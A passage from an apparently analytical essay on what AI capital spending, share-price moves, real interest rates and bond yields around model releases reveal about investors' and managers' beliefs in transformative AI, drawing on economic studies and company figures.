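The most obvious reason for the growing investment is demand for existing models. Microsoft's Amy Hood said in October 2026 that "we still have demand that exceeds supply". Chittum reports that revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, had grown 48%, while Google Cloud's had more than doubled. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype* made the same case with data from 2024 and early 2025, when demand for AI already exceeded what cloud providers could supply. Customer demand explains why a company would buy chips to run existing models. Private knowledge would be a better explanation if a company bought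 chips for research well ahead of its sales, especially if its cloud business was slowing.

Companies may also spend because they fear falling behind. Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 result by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz that companies together invest too much when the winner of a research race takes most of the market, because each invests as though it might win. For example, if five companies each build enough to serve 30% of a market, they can serve 150% of it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted an "overbuild" in a podcast interview because "everybody's going to race", according to *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI*. In a race, companies raise their spending together, often soon after a rival's announcement. A company that acts on its own test results can be expected to raise its spending alone sometimes, and to keep spending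 when its rivals cut back.

Suppliers can create demand by financing their customers. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a laboratory and the laboratory spends it on the company's chips, sales rise by $10 billion even though no outside customer has paid anything. To judge such orders, an outsider would need to know how much of the money came from the buyer's revenue or from independent lenders. The terms of the financing also matter, because the supplier may have seen the laboratory's unreleased models. Buying shares that could become worthless shows more confidence than lending against chips that the supplier can take back. Some Oracle customers pay in advance or bring their own chips. Their orders are better evidence of what they believe because they are risking their own money.

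Easy credit can have a similar effect. The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* cites a Moody's estimate that the four large cloud companies, Oracle and CoreWeave have about $460 billion of direct debt. Interest rates have not been especially low, but lenders may still offer good terms to companies with strong balance sheets. If spending depends on credit, it should fall first at the weakest borrowers when borrowing gets more expensive, whatever their managers know about AI. S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to one notch above junk in June 2026, and Oracle already expects its capex to peak soon.

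Finally, some of today's spending follows from decisions that managers made years ago. In June 2025, Microsoft had $92.7 billion of signed leases that had not yet started, and by March 2026 it had $196.6 billion. Some will not start until its 2031 financial year, so part of its capex then could reflect what managers believed in 2025. New orders, cancellations and changes to guidance are better evidence of what managers know now. The increase in the companies' 2026 guidance during the year was therefore more informative than the total, although higher component prices explain part of the increase.

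### The telecommunications boom

Companies can invest far too much in a technology that really is improving quickly, as they did in telecommunications in the late 1990s. That investment peaked at about 1.5% of US GDP, according to Wachter and Wachter. They put AI infrastructure spending at 1.2% in 2025 and a forecast 2.4% in 2026, though the AI figures compare five companies' worldwide capex with US GDP alone, and some of that capex is unrelated to AI.

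Telecommunications companies laid huge amounts of fibre-optic cable. Engineers also learned to send many colours of light through one fibre at once, so each fibre could carry far more data. Internet traffic was growing fast, but not as fast as many people in the industry believed. A popular claim was that it doubled every 100 days, or grew about 12.5-fold a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T Labs, estimated in 1998 that it doubled about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold at the first rate and 8-fold at the second.

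The technology was improving, but the amount of spending reflected a bad forecast of demand, so it was no guide to how fast. Technical progress even made the glut worse, because companies needed fewer fibres to carry the same traffic.

AI companies have less time to wait for demand to catch up than fibre companies had. Fibre can stay in the ground for decades, while Wachter and Wachter assume that AI servers and chips last about four years. This gives managers more reason to be careful, which makes their spending somewhat better evidence than the fibre boom was. Microsoft also says it is short of capacity now, whereas much of the new fibre went unused. But the forecasts behind the next round of data centres can be wrong even if demand for today's models is real.

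### Share prices after spending increases

If shareholders thought higher capex meant managers had seen something impressive, share prices should rise when companies raise their spending plans. But in July 2026, Alphabet's shares fell more than 7% after it reported a record quarterly profit and raised its 2026 capex forecast by $15 billion, according to The Daily Upside.

The reaction in October was harder to interpret. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13%, their worst day ever, and Amazon's fell about 7%. Microsoft, which had spent less than analysts expected, rose about 4%. Investors may have been reacting to capex, but also to results, since Alphabet and Amazon had missed forecasts for revenue and profit while Microsoft had beaten them. Growth in Google's search revenue had slowed from 17% to 12% in a quarter. Alphabet lost $500 billion of market value, about two and a half times its capex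 for 2026, so investors must have been worried about more than that year's spending.

A share price measures expected profit, not capability. Chittum quotes an analyst's note on investors' fear that AI is "cannibalizing the franchise" at Google. If that fear is right, faster progress could lower Alphabet's share price. Rapid progress could also start a price war that benefits customers more than shareholders. The share-price falls suggest that investors do not treat capex as a reliable sign of good news for the company, but they are weak evidence about whether managers know of better models.

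### Should faster AI raise interest rates?

Bond prices avoid some of these problems because a government bond pays the same whichever company wins. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected AI to transform the economy, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. People save less when they expect to be much richer, and also when they think AI might kill everyone, so borrowers must offer them more. A simple version of the relationship is

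$$r = \rho + m + \gamma g$$

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, m is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, expected growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%. Expected growth of 30% a year, which Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI, gives 31%. An extinction risk of 1% a year adds one percentage point to the rate.

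Chow, Halperin and Mazlish checked the link between growth and real interest rates using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and inflation forecasts for 89 countries. Higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates. In the forum post that first set out the argument, they noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it.

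Real rates have risen since then, but apparently not because of AI. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, study the natural rate, which is the real short-term interest rate that would prevail after temporary shocks had passed. Many estimates of this rate for the United States have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch found that four such estimates each fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points during the three-day windows around AI model releases. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise since 2020, and news from the central bank explained none of it.

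This might mean that investors do not expect transformative AI soon, but the theory may also be wrong. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If growth brings new products that people badly want, for instance, they may still have good reason to save.

Interest rates also depend on who receives the gains from AI. In a model by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero (summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). The gains can go mainly to people who own risky assets. Other people, whose wages may suffer, still want to hold safe bonds, which pushes interest rates down. An earlier model by Maresca (2025) predicted that expectations of transformative AI would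 push rates up, so even the direction of the effect depends on the assumptions.

Interest rates can also stay low when expectations for AI are very high, because uncertainty about the future leads people to save more. In Wachter and Wachter's model, expected long-term growth is about 7% a year, but the interest rate on safe assets rises by only about half a percentage point.

### Bond yields around model releases

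*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests how bond investors react to AI news. The July 2026 version examines US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. On average, yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

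Yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates, keeping the number of dates in each year the same. With a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, a result as strong as the real one would appear by chance about 4% of the time, after adjusting for the many maturities they tested. With 30 days on each side, the figure was 13%, so the longer window provides much weaker evidence.

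They then used Metaculus, a forecasting website, to sort the releases into two groups. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the dates of 17 releases and later around the dates of the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around releases in the first group. Dropping any one release made little difference, and controlling for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news did not remove the pattern at longer maturities. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly did not react.

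Under the simple formula, falling yields imply lower expected growth or a lower chance of extinction. If lower expected growth explained the whole fall, each release would have cut investors' forecast of annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or 1.5 points over all 30 releases. It would be odd for investors to expect so much less growth after signs of faster AI progress, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations, including Maresca's.

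Lustig, Kung and Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that good news about AI makes government debt safer. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises much more than government spending, so the government can repay its debts more easily. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth should lower yields by about 0.7 points. In an earlier set of 17 releases, ten-year yields fell by 0.09 points over 15 days, so each release would have raised expected growth by only about 0.01 points. Andrews and Farboodi reply that, if this explanation were right, the price of insurance against a US government default should have fallen around releases, but it mostly did not.

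Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of models that developers keep on their own servers, but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Investors may therefore care about who will profit from AI as well as how fast it is improving. The later study by Christensen and Rudebusch also found that yields fell around AI releases, but it took its dates from this earlier research, so it is not an independent confirmation.

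These studies measure how investors react to public model releases. The only hint that some investors knew more is that yields started to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the average release. Andrews and Farboodi point out that developers had given some outside experts early access, so information could have leaked. Even if it did, those investors were only two or three weeks ahead of the public. The early fall may also have been a reaction to an earlier release, because models came out so close together in 2025 that the days before one release often came just after another.
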